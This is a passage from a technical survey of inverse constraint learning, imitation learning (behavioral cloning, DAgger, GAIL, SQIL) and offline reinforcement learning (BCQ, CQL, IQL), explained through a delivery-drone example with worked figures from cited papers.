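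The alternating loop has the same weakness. Many reinforcement learning methods reward some randomness in the policy, so the learner visits every reachable state now and then. Forbidding another state the expert didn't visit therefore always increases the learner's penalty.

Designers can resist this with a stopping threshold, a list of plausible bans or a penalty on the number of bans. Liu and colleagues describe a neural-network version by Malik and others that penalizes the network for marking behavior as infeasible. All of these methods favor treating behavior as allowed, and the designers decide how strongly. They help with the road because banning it explains so little of the demonstrations, but they would also remove a real ban that explains equally little.

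Kim, Swamy and colleagues instead add evidence from other tasks. People on different errands in the same place usually have to follow the same rules. If the walker sometimes visits a bakery on the long road, those recordings show that the road is allowed, while the lawn stays empty on every errand. The method trains a single constraint on the recordings of all the tasks together, with a separate known reward for each task.

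One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through walls but received a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from experts who avoided them. Ten tasks led from the left side of the maze to different cells in the rightmost column. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each place, also failed. The constraint trained on all ten tasks together approximately reproduced the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both performance and safety.

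Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim, Swamy and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct, optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to get more reward by breaking the rule. A nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves would need 648 such policies. A weaker guarantee is more practical. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, enough recorded tasks produce a constraint that works well on average. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But a constraint that works well on average may still let the drone cross the playground on a rare errand.

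More errands don't help with the roof, since the walker can't fly to the bakery either.

### Too close to stop

Even a learner with plenty of varied demonstrations may not learn the rule the expert had in mind. Suppose it watches skilled drivers in a car that can brake at 5 m/s². A car traveling at speed $v$ with braking $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s, that is $400/10 = 40$ meters. A driver who never hits a wall is therefore never 30 meters from one while driving straight at it at that speed. The learner sees no such state in the recordings and marks it as forbidden, although the only thing the driver is trying to avoid is the wall.

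*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens in general. The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as the car touching the wall. The *unavoidable-failure set*, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube, also contains every state from which nothing the system does is guaranteed to prevent the failure. The 30-meter state belongs only to this larger set.

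Their lemma compares two drivers with the same goal, one who must stay out of the failure set and one who must stay out of the unavoidable-failure set. The first driver must also stay out of the unavoidable-failure set, because entering it would lead to a crash. The second also stays out of the failure set, because the unavoidable-failure set contains it. The two drivers therefore have the same permitted behavior and the same best behavior, so no amount of safe driving can reveal which rule a driver is following.

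Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealized version of the alternating loop learns the larger set in one round. An unconstrained learner with some randomness reaches every state. The expert, who is also somewhat random, reaches every state outside the unavoidable-failure set and none inside it. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

$$c(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

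where $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits state $s$. This is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. The proof depends on the expert visiting every safe state, which is more plausible when the data cover many tasks. If the expert skips some safe states, the classifier forbids those as well, and the learner is back to banning too much.

Qadri and colleagues tested this by simulating two cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, one of which could change speed and direction much more sharply than the other. For each car, they trained a constraint on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and separately calculated the unavoidable-failure set from the car's equations of motion. The learned regions resembled the calculated ones, and the less agile car had the larger region. Earlier experiments had mostly used agile systems, for which the failure set and the unavoidable-failure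 set are nearly identical, so the difference was easy to miss.

The difference matters when a robot uses a limit learned from a machine with different abilities. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 20 meters to stop from 20 m/s. It could still stop in time from 30 meters away, but the learned limit forbids it to be that close at that speed, so it has to start braking as early as the car with weaker brakes.

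Suppose we instead give the weaker car a limit learned from the stronger one. If its software brakes only when the car reaches the limit, the car starts braking 20 meters from the wall and hits it at about 14 m/s. Software that plans ahead using the car's actual braking ability avoids the crash by slowing down earlier to stay out of the forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues assume this kind of planning in their analysis and find that the resulting behavior is safe but may be more cautious than necessary.

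For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines with different abilities and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Being 30 meters from the wall at 20 m/s would no longer be forbidden, since only the constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes rules it out. As cars with better brakes were added, the forbidden region would shrink toward the wall itself.

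### Imagining what the expert could have done better

Finding more efficient alternatives to a demonstration normally requires either exact knowledge of how the system moves or new trials, which can be dangerous when the purpose is to learn what is unsafe. Some offline methods avoid new trials but need a second dataset from policies that may already have broken the rules. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use neither new trials nor a second dataset in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

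The method first trains a model on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly at random, and uses the model to predict where the changed actions would lead. It compares the reward predicted for the changed actions with the reward predicted for the expert's own, including an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. If the changed actions have a higher predicted reward, the method treats them as an example of forbidden behavior. For example, a slightly changed walk might cut a corner of the lawn and arrive earlier.

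Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert's behavior is the best the rules permit, and a variation on it, followed by behavior that obeys the rules, earns more reward. If the variation broke no rule, the expert could have done better by using it, which contradicts the assumption. The variation must therefore break a rule somewhere. The proof doesn't show where, so the method raises the constraint's average value over the whole variation, which can mark some safe states as unsafe.

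The method also uses the demonstrations directly. At the best permitted solution, any small change that would increase the reward must violate a constraint. Training therefore favors constraints that explain why the expert didn't make such changes.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also used possibly unsafe data. A planner using the learned constraints spent less time in forbidden areas in all four mazes. In the maze with the largest improvement, the share of time spent there fell from 17.4 to 4.2 percent.

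The tests also included five simulated robots with more complex bodies. The constraint learner produced 34.6 to 96.8 percent fewer violations than ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 steps per thousand while the reward rose slightly. For three of the five robots, the extra safety came with some loss of reward. The constraint learner used only 50,000 recorded steps by experts, while the other methods also had 200,000 steps of weaker and possibly unsafe behavior.

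All these tests took place in simulation with a known reward. The method also depends on the model's predictions for actions the expert didn't take, for which it has the least data. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut through a hedge, the learner may conclude that the expert was forbidden to use it. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, along with having to adjust the weights of the training objectives for each environment.

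### A limit can hide a preference

So far, the learner has known the reward and had to find the constraint. Problems also arise when the learner knows the constraint and has to find the reward. Suppose a neighbor lets the walker cut through a garden on at most three mornings in four, and the walker does so exactly that often. The learner knows the rule and wants to find out how much the walker likes the garden.

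Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a case in which the garden is worth 2, the ordinary path is worth 0, and $\beta = 1$. Without the neighbor's rule, the walker would use the garden on 88 percent of mornings, and the learner could calculate the difference in reward from the frequencies as $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. With the rule, the walker uses the garden on 75 percent of mornings, and the same calculation gives $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$.

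A learner that ignores the rule therefore underestimates how much the walker likes the garden. A learner that accounts for the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because a walker for whom it was 2, 20 or 2,000 would also use the garden on exactly 75 percent of mornings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a constraint *active* when behavior is right at the limit, and they prove in general that active constraints enlarge the feasible reward set in this way. The extra uncertainty does no harm while the rule stays the same, but if the neighbor drops the rule, the learner can't tell whether the walker would then use the garden on 75 percent of mornings or on all of them.

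Designers can sometimes recover the reward by assuming that it depends on only a few known features. This works when the features are different enough from the constraint and from potential shaping, which no behavior can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a mathematical test for this condition.

### What the expert wanted and could do

Constraint inference works only if the learner has the demonstrator's goal right. If the walker takes the path every morning to chat with a friend who lives on it, crossing the lawn wouldn't serve that goal, but a learner that assumes the walker cares only about time will still infer that crossing it is prohibited. Some methods therefore learn goals and constraints together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for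 constraints that all of them share. If people with very different preferences all avoid the lawn, a shared rule explains this better than a friend they all happen to visit.

The expert's behavior also has to be close to the best permitted, or a quicker route may be one they overlooked. Chou and colleagues assume a limit on how much worse than the best the expert can be. If a walk takes $c$ minutes and is at most a fraction $\delta$ longer than necessary, the learner can infer a prohibition only on routes that take less than $c/(1+\delta)$ minutes. For a ten-minute walk at most 25 percent longer than necessary, that means routes under eight minutes, so the six-minute route across the lawn still counts as forbidden. If the walk could be twice as long as necessary, the cutoff is five minutes and the learner can conclude nothing about the lawn.

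The cutoff is hard to choose when people give the demonstrations. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated alternatives that cost less than 90 percent of the demonstration as certainly unsafe. Above that cutoff, they lowered the probability that an alternative was unsafe, reaching zero as its cost approached the demonstration's. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that departures from optimal behavior can make the inferred constraint much less accurate. When they knew the constraint's form and had to estimate only one number, they used a single demonstration to estimate one robot's limit as −2.98, when the true value was −3. For another robot, whose demonstration fit the conditions for optimal behavior less well, they estimated −2.05 instead of −3.

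Finally, the learner needs a correct model of what the expert could do. If the walker's options wrongly include flying over the roof, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm bans the roof first, because that explains more than any other ban, and the lawn second. This is by design, since Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behavior that is "infeasible or prohibited". Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A car with a more powerful engine should keep the first limit and drop the second, but the learned constraints don't record which limit came from the law.

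## What imitation learners do outside the demonstrations

The methods described so far infer a reward or a constraint to explain why an action is missing from the demonstrations. Imitation learning skips this inference and trains a policy to act as the expert did. The training objective largely determines what a drone trained this way does when a fence closes the path or a gust carries it over the lawn.

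Behavioral cloning raises the probability of the demonstrated action in each recorded state and lowers the probability of the others. Its objective has no term for states missing from the recordings, so training doesn't correct the clone's behavior there. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) point out in *SQIL* that a cloned network can give arbitrary values to actions in such states.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner trained to imitate it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where no demonstration showed what to do, and it often stayed stuck there.

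### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a trip takes 100 steps, and the clone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong move in each familiar state. If it recovered after every mistake, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong moves per trip. If the first mistake instead takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later move is wrong too, the average is about 4.9. For a trip twice as long, that average rises to about 19.

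Researchers call this *compounding error*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a clone's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each of the $T$ steps costs at most 1, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi_E) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of the clone $\hat\pi$ or the expert $\pi_E$. Some tasks reach this rate of growth, so a better proof couldn't remove the square for cloning in general.

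More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human's laps to train a controller to steer a kart in a racing game. The kart kept falling off the track, and extra laps made no difference because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The learner drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reaches. The designers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. With enough rounds, the extra penalty is roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to the task's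 length. If one wrong move can ruin the rest of the trip, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra penalty again grows with the square of the task's length.

A person would watch the drone drift over the lawn and tell it to turn back to the path. The drone has to reach the playground before anyone can correct it there, so the designers would want to train it while the children are indoors. Some imitators reduce the risk by asking for help when they are unsure. But these corrections won't teach the drone to use the roof. The person names one action in each state, and if they always name "take the path" at the gate, training lowers the probability of flying just as before.

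### When copying is enough

Plain cloning often does better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone of a deterministic expert loses at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

in expected reward. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward a trip can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most 1.4 percent of $R$, whether a trip takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

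The proof is about whole trips. A clone that copies the expert throughout loses nothing, and one that departs loses at most $R$. Until the first departure, both have visited the same states, so the chance of a departure is the same whether we follow the clone or the expert, and we can estimate it from the demonstrations. The older analysis bounded the error at each step and multiplied that bound by the number of steps, which overstates the chance of a departure when one network makes every decision.

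This guarantee requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that their number doesn't grow with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues' tests probably violated the first condition. The kart's controller was a linear function of a small image, which is unlikely to match a human driver exactly, and the expert for Mario used internal game data that the learner didn't have. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

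The guarantee also works by keeping the clone away from unfamiliar states, so it doesn't help a drone that the wind has blown off course. Reddy and colleagues tested a cloned driver in a simulated car race. From the usual starting position, the clone scored 698 and the expert scored 704. When they turned the car sideways at the start, a position no demonstration contained, the expert scored 480 and the clone scored −45. The clone tended to drive straight ahead into the grass.

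Foster and colleagues' argument is based on how often an imitator exactly matches the demonstrator. This suits choices such as left or right, or the next word of a text, but a copied steering angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous actions like steering, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own.

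The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilize that system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any clone that imitates well therefore destabilizes one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to larger errors than cloning at first, but those errors didn't build up, and doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy.

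The result covers any method that learns only from an expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. Experts can avoid the problem by providing demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. More complex policies can also help, such as those that use *action chunking*, in which a robot predicts several moves at once and carries them out before it looks again. In inherently unstable systems, a better policy isn't enough, but broad demonstrations still help.

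Action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of moves from one observation, is now common in robotics. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that methods for making single-move policies more robust do substantially worse than action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) explains that chunking helps because a robot choosing its tenth move relies on what it saw nine moves earlier, before it had drifted far from the demonstrations.

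A robot trained by imitation doesn't necessarily recover from its mistakes. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether their effects grew or shrank. The effects grew in many states and clearly shrank in only a few. Having the policy replan from a new observation rarely reversed the growth.

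### Certain where there are no data

Designers often start with a clone of the expert and train it further on a real reward. They subtract a KL penalty from that reward when the new policy departs from the clone, to keep it close to the expert's behavior. This works well only if the clone is uncertain in states the expert never visited, so that the penalty is weak there and the new policy can learn better actions.

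Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Robot policies often output an average action and a variance, which is how widely actions spread around that average. In common neural-network clones, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The training objective rewards fitting the demonstrations and doesn't require a large variance away from them.

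We can see the effect on the penalty when both policies have the same spread. If $\sigma_0$ is the clone's standard deviation, and $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the new policy's and the clone's average actions, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.5 between the averages, the penalty is 0.5 when $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ and 50 when $\sigma_0 = 0.05$. The drone's penalties for departing from the clone would thus be heaviest over the lawn, where the clone's choice of action is little better than a guess. The gradients, which determine how much each training step changes the policy, grow at the same rate and can make training unstable.

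Rudner and colleagues tested this by keeping a clone's average actions fixed and changing only its variance. With smaller variances, the penalties and gradients grew extremely large, and the new policy learned slowly or not at all. In another experiment, a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door. All the reference policies had the same average actions, which alone opened the door about 80 percent of the time. When a neural network set the reference policy's variance, the policy trained against that reference succeeded at most 20 percent of the time.

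Common ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, such as combining several networks or randomly switching off parts of one, didn't solve the problem. Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the penalty, but that wasn't enough either, because the variance also has to rise away from the demonstrations so that the clone's worst guesses count the least.

Rudner and colleagues address this with a *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian model that bases its predictions on how similar a new state is to the recorded ones. Its variance rises with distance from the data. With this variance, the hand opened the door almost every time. On a simulated running task, a single demonstration worked as well as fifteen. But with 15,000 data points, each round of training took about 47 seconds instead of 12. Bayesian imitators can also serve as reference policies when developers fine-tune language models.

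### Practicing against the demonstrations

Other imitators practice without a real reward, so their designers have to construct one from the demonstrations. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) start from the goal of visiting each state and taking each action exactly as often as the expert. With a limited number of recordings, this would forbid every unrecorded combination "simply due to lack of data". They therefore train a network to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, which gives similar behavior similar scores. If $D$ is the probability the network assigns to the expert, it minimizes

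$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D)],$$

and the learner's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the opposite probability, but the method is the same.) The learner practices to increase this reward, the classifier trains on the new behavior, and the two steps repeat.

For a simulated humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert at every number of demonstrations tested, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task, and GAIL required about as much practice as it took to train the expert from a known reward.

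The learner gets a reward near zero, the lowest possible, for anything the expert never did. The original version of the method also gives zero for ending a task, so a learner collecting positive rewards has a reason to keep going. Reddy and colleagues found that this helped in two Atari games where the aim is to stay alive. A drone with the same incentive might hover along the path instead of reaching its destination.

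Reddy and colleagues' own method, SQIL, does without the classifier. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1, and every step the learner takes in practice gets 0. The learner estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action by minimizing

$$\delta^2(\text{demonstrations}, 1) + \lambda\,\delta^2(\text{practice}, 0),$$

where $\lambda$ weights the practice data and $\delta^2(\mathcal{D}, r)$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of

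$$\Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big)^2.$$

The last term estimates the future reward from the next state $s'$, so an action with zero reward can still have a high value if it leads back to demonstrated states. A drone over the lawn would learn to return to the path, even though nobody demonstrated that maneuver. But a shortcut that skips part of the path gives up the reward for the skipped steps.

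In the race where the car started sideways, SQIL's car turned sharply back through the grass to the road and scored 375, compared with −45 for behavioral cloning and −97 for GAIL. In a lunar landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL succeeded 89 percent of the time, but only 12 percent when trained without practice, so the recordings alone weren't enough for it to learn to recover.

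SQIL also gives a reward of zero to the learner's own steps even when they match the expert's, so the reward for imitation declines as the learner improves. Reddy and colleagues limit this by drawing half of each training batch from the demonstrations and stopping training at convergence.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that a learner's own attempts shouldn't count as bad behavior, since some of them succeed. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish those attempts from the expert's demonstrations. Once the learner performs like the expert, the classifier can separate the two only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in an image. When a simulated robot arm learned to lift an object, the classifier increasingly misclassified even new demonstrations by the same expert as the learner's attempts.

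Xu and Denil treat practice as an unlabeled mixture in which a share $\eta$ succeeds. If the successes resemble the demonstrations, we can estimate the classifier's loss on failures by taking its loss on all practice and subtracting $\eta$ times its loss from labeling demonstrations as failures. The new objective is

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] + \max\Big(0,\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D)]\Big),$$

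where $D$ is now the probability of success. The maximum is there because a loss on failures can't be negative, although the estimate can be. In practice, training allows a little slack and pushes the estimate back up when it falls too low.

With this objective, the arm lifted the object almost as well as the expert. It also stacked blocks much better than with GAIL, though not perfectly. The result depended on $\eta$, which Xu and Denil chose by trial and error. Low values made the classifier label everything a failure, high values made it label everything a success, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. The true share of successes rises as the learner improves, but the method keeps $\eta$ fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5, but with stored recordings instead of new practice.

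Xu and Denil used the same technique to make a robot more cautious. One robot arm, trained on scores from a reward model, had learned to drop the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view, where the model still gave high scores. They trained a classifier to recognize states where the scores were reliable and set the reward to zero everywhere else, so this behavior no longer earned a reward.

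### One flight over the roof

To compare the methods, suppose every demonstration uses the path, but the drone itself takes the path half the time, the roof a quarter and the lawn a quarter. The roof is a good route that the walker couldn't demonstrate, and the lawn is the playground. We treat each route as one action with its own score.

| Method | Path | Roof | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning (no reward) | Probability rises toward 1 | Probability falls toward 0 | Probability falls toward 0 |
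| GAIL | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| SQIL | 1 if demonstrated, 0 in practice | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-unlabeled, $\eta = 0.5$ | High | Can be 0 | Can be 0 |
| Positive-unlabeled, $\eta = 0.75$ | High | Shares at least the path's reward with the lawn | Shares at least the path's reward with the roof |

The GAIL figures follow from the best possible classifier, which gives the path a probability of $1/(1+0.5) = 2/3$ of coming from the expert and the other routes a probability of zero.

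The positive-unlabeled method keeps the estimated loss on failures at or above zero, so practice must earn, on average, at least $\eta$ times the reward of the demonstrations. At $\eta = 0.5$, the drone's trips along the path already satisfy this condition. At $\eta = 0.75$, the true share of good trips, the rewards for the roof and the lawn must add up to at least the path's reward. The drone's designers would want all of it to go to the roof, but giving it all to the lawn satisfies the condition equally well. Xu and Denil note that the choice depends on the classifier's built-in tendencies. A camera image from just above the grass probably looks more like the walker's route than a view from above the roof does, so the lawn may well get the higher reward.

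None of these objectives represents the reason a route is missing. The recordings, and therefore the trained drone, are the same whether the walker can't fly or dislikes flying. The designers' choice of objective determines how the drone treats the missing routes. GAIL and SQIL give them the lowest reward, as if the walker had rejected each one, while the positive-unlabeled method assumes that a fixed share of what the drone tries is acceptable. Designers who pick SQIL because it is easy to program are therefore also training the drone to stay off the roof.

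## How offline reinforcement learning treats actions missing from its data

Unlike an imitator, an offline reinforcement learner also has the recorded rewards, so the drone can learn to prefer the path even if most people took the road. It can also do better than anyone in the log using only recorded actions, by joining the quick first half of one person's trip to the quick second half of another's. But a learner that compares all its options also has to estimate values for crossing the roof and the lawn, which no one in the log did.

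### Why the luckiest guess wins

Most offline methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each step in the log, training moves this estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including those nobody took there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no data correct the values of these actions, so the maximum may select one only because its initial value happened to be high.

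Suppose a state has ten actions. The log contains only one of them, and the learner correctly estimates its value as 1. The nine untried actions are all worth 0, but the learner's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the nine is about 1.5 on average and exceeds 1 about 79 percent of the time. Because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, it usually picks a worthless one. On average, it expects about 1.55 from this state and gets 0.21.

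The error also spreads to recorded actions. If a recorded action leads to this state and earns no reward itself, its true value with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.9, but the learner estimates about 1.4.

A system that can practice would try the overrated action, get no reward and lower its estimate, but a system limited to a fixed log can't try the action, so the error remains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) explain in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that such errors can even help during practice, because they lead the system to explore.

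Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same data, which the first collected through its own trials. The second did much worse in every run. In another test, a learner received a million steps from an expert but soon preferred actions the expert hadn't taken, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

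*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how large these errors in estimated value can be. A common safeguard is to train several networks and use the lowest estimate. On one Hopper dataset, the lower of two estimates was too high by about 26 trillion, and the lowest of twenty was still too high by 885,000.

### Keeping the learner near the log

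Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum only over actions like those in the log. A network trained on the log proposes several actions for the current state, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value. The method is equivalent to behavior cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments.

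Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in environments without chance, a simplified version of BCQ finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, so it does at least as well as the people in the log. BCQ also did much better than a demonstrator who acted at random 30 percent of the time, because it could separate the good recorded actions from the bad ones. It treats an untried action as unavailable, so the drone never chooses the roof.

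Kumar and colleagues' method, CQL (conservative Q-learning), keeps every action available but lowers the values of those the log doesn't support. In each recorded state, it minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{prediction error})^2.$$

The first term lowers the values of actions the learner's policy $\pi$ favors and raises the values of actions in the log. With a large enough $\alpha$, the learner's estimate of its policy's value, averaged over the policy's actions, is no higher than the true value.

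Of the offline methods tested on human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, only CQL beat cloning, although most scores were very low. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, its best score for opening a door was 9.9, compared with 0.5 for cloning. It did better on mazes that required joining parts of different recordings. In two medium-sized mazes where cloning scored zero, CQL scored 61 and 54.

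In an idealized case, CQL amounts to a penalty for departing from the log. If the drone always takes a route that people took with frequency $f$, the penalty is proportional to $1/f - 1$. For a road people took on 18 mornings in 1,000, this factor is about 55. It would be the same for 18,000 mornings in a million, even though that would be enough data to estimate the road's travel time very precisely. Designers can use a smaller $\alpha$ as the log grows, but the formula itself penalizes an action for being rare.

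Other methods subtract a penalty that depends on the number of recorded tries $n$:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

With $c$ at 10 minutes, the road's penalty is 2.4 minutes after 18 trips and 0.07 minutes after 18,000. This works for actions that are missing by chance, because a longer log reduces their penalty, but the roof's count stays at zero however long the log is. The learner typically gives an action with no recorded tries the lowest possible value. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

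A third approach is to avoid estimating the values of untried actions during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a method, IQL, that estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state from the recorded actions alone but weights errors unequally. If a recorded action is better than the current estimate, its squared error gets a weight of $\tau$, and otherwise $1-\tau$. Suppose people took the path and the road equally often. With $\tau = 0.5$, the estimate is the average, −12 minutes. With $\tau = 0.9$, it is −10.4, close to the value of the better route. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action.

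The method uses unequal weights only to compare actions. It averages over chance outcomes, so one trip with a lucky tailwind doesn't make a bad route look good. It then trains a policy by cloning the recorded actions with weights proportional to $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$. With $\eta = 1$, a path trip counts about 55 times as much as a road trip, and the drone takes the path about 98 percent of the time. Cloning also lowers the probability of the roof, even though the method never assigns it a value.

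Keeping a policy close to the logged actions doesn't remove every overestimate of value. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a change to TD3BC, a method that adds a cloning term to reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to those actions. Using a second, more cautious policy to supply the actions for the value updates reduced the error in the value estimates by 87 to 95 percent on three running tasks and by 28 to 42 percent on three mazes.

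### Good behavior from the wrong reward

When a learner must stay close to its recorded data, that data may determine its behavior more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using IQL, CQL, two algorithms with proven pessimism guarantees (ATAC and PSPI), and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward.

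Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and covered three simulated robots. The table gives ATAC's scores on six of them, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from many different policies.

| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Cloning | True reward | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
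| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

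On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, which the reversed reward turns into a penalty. Yet the robot trained on the reversed reward stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while the policy that collected the data lasted 457 steps on average.

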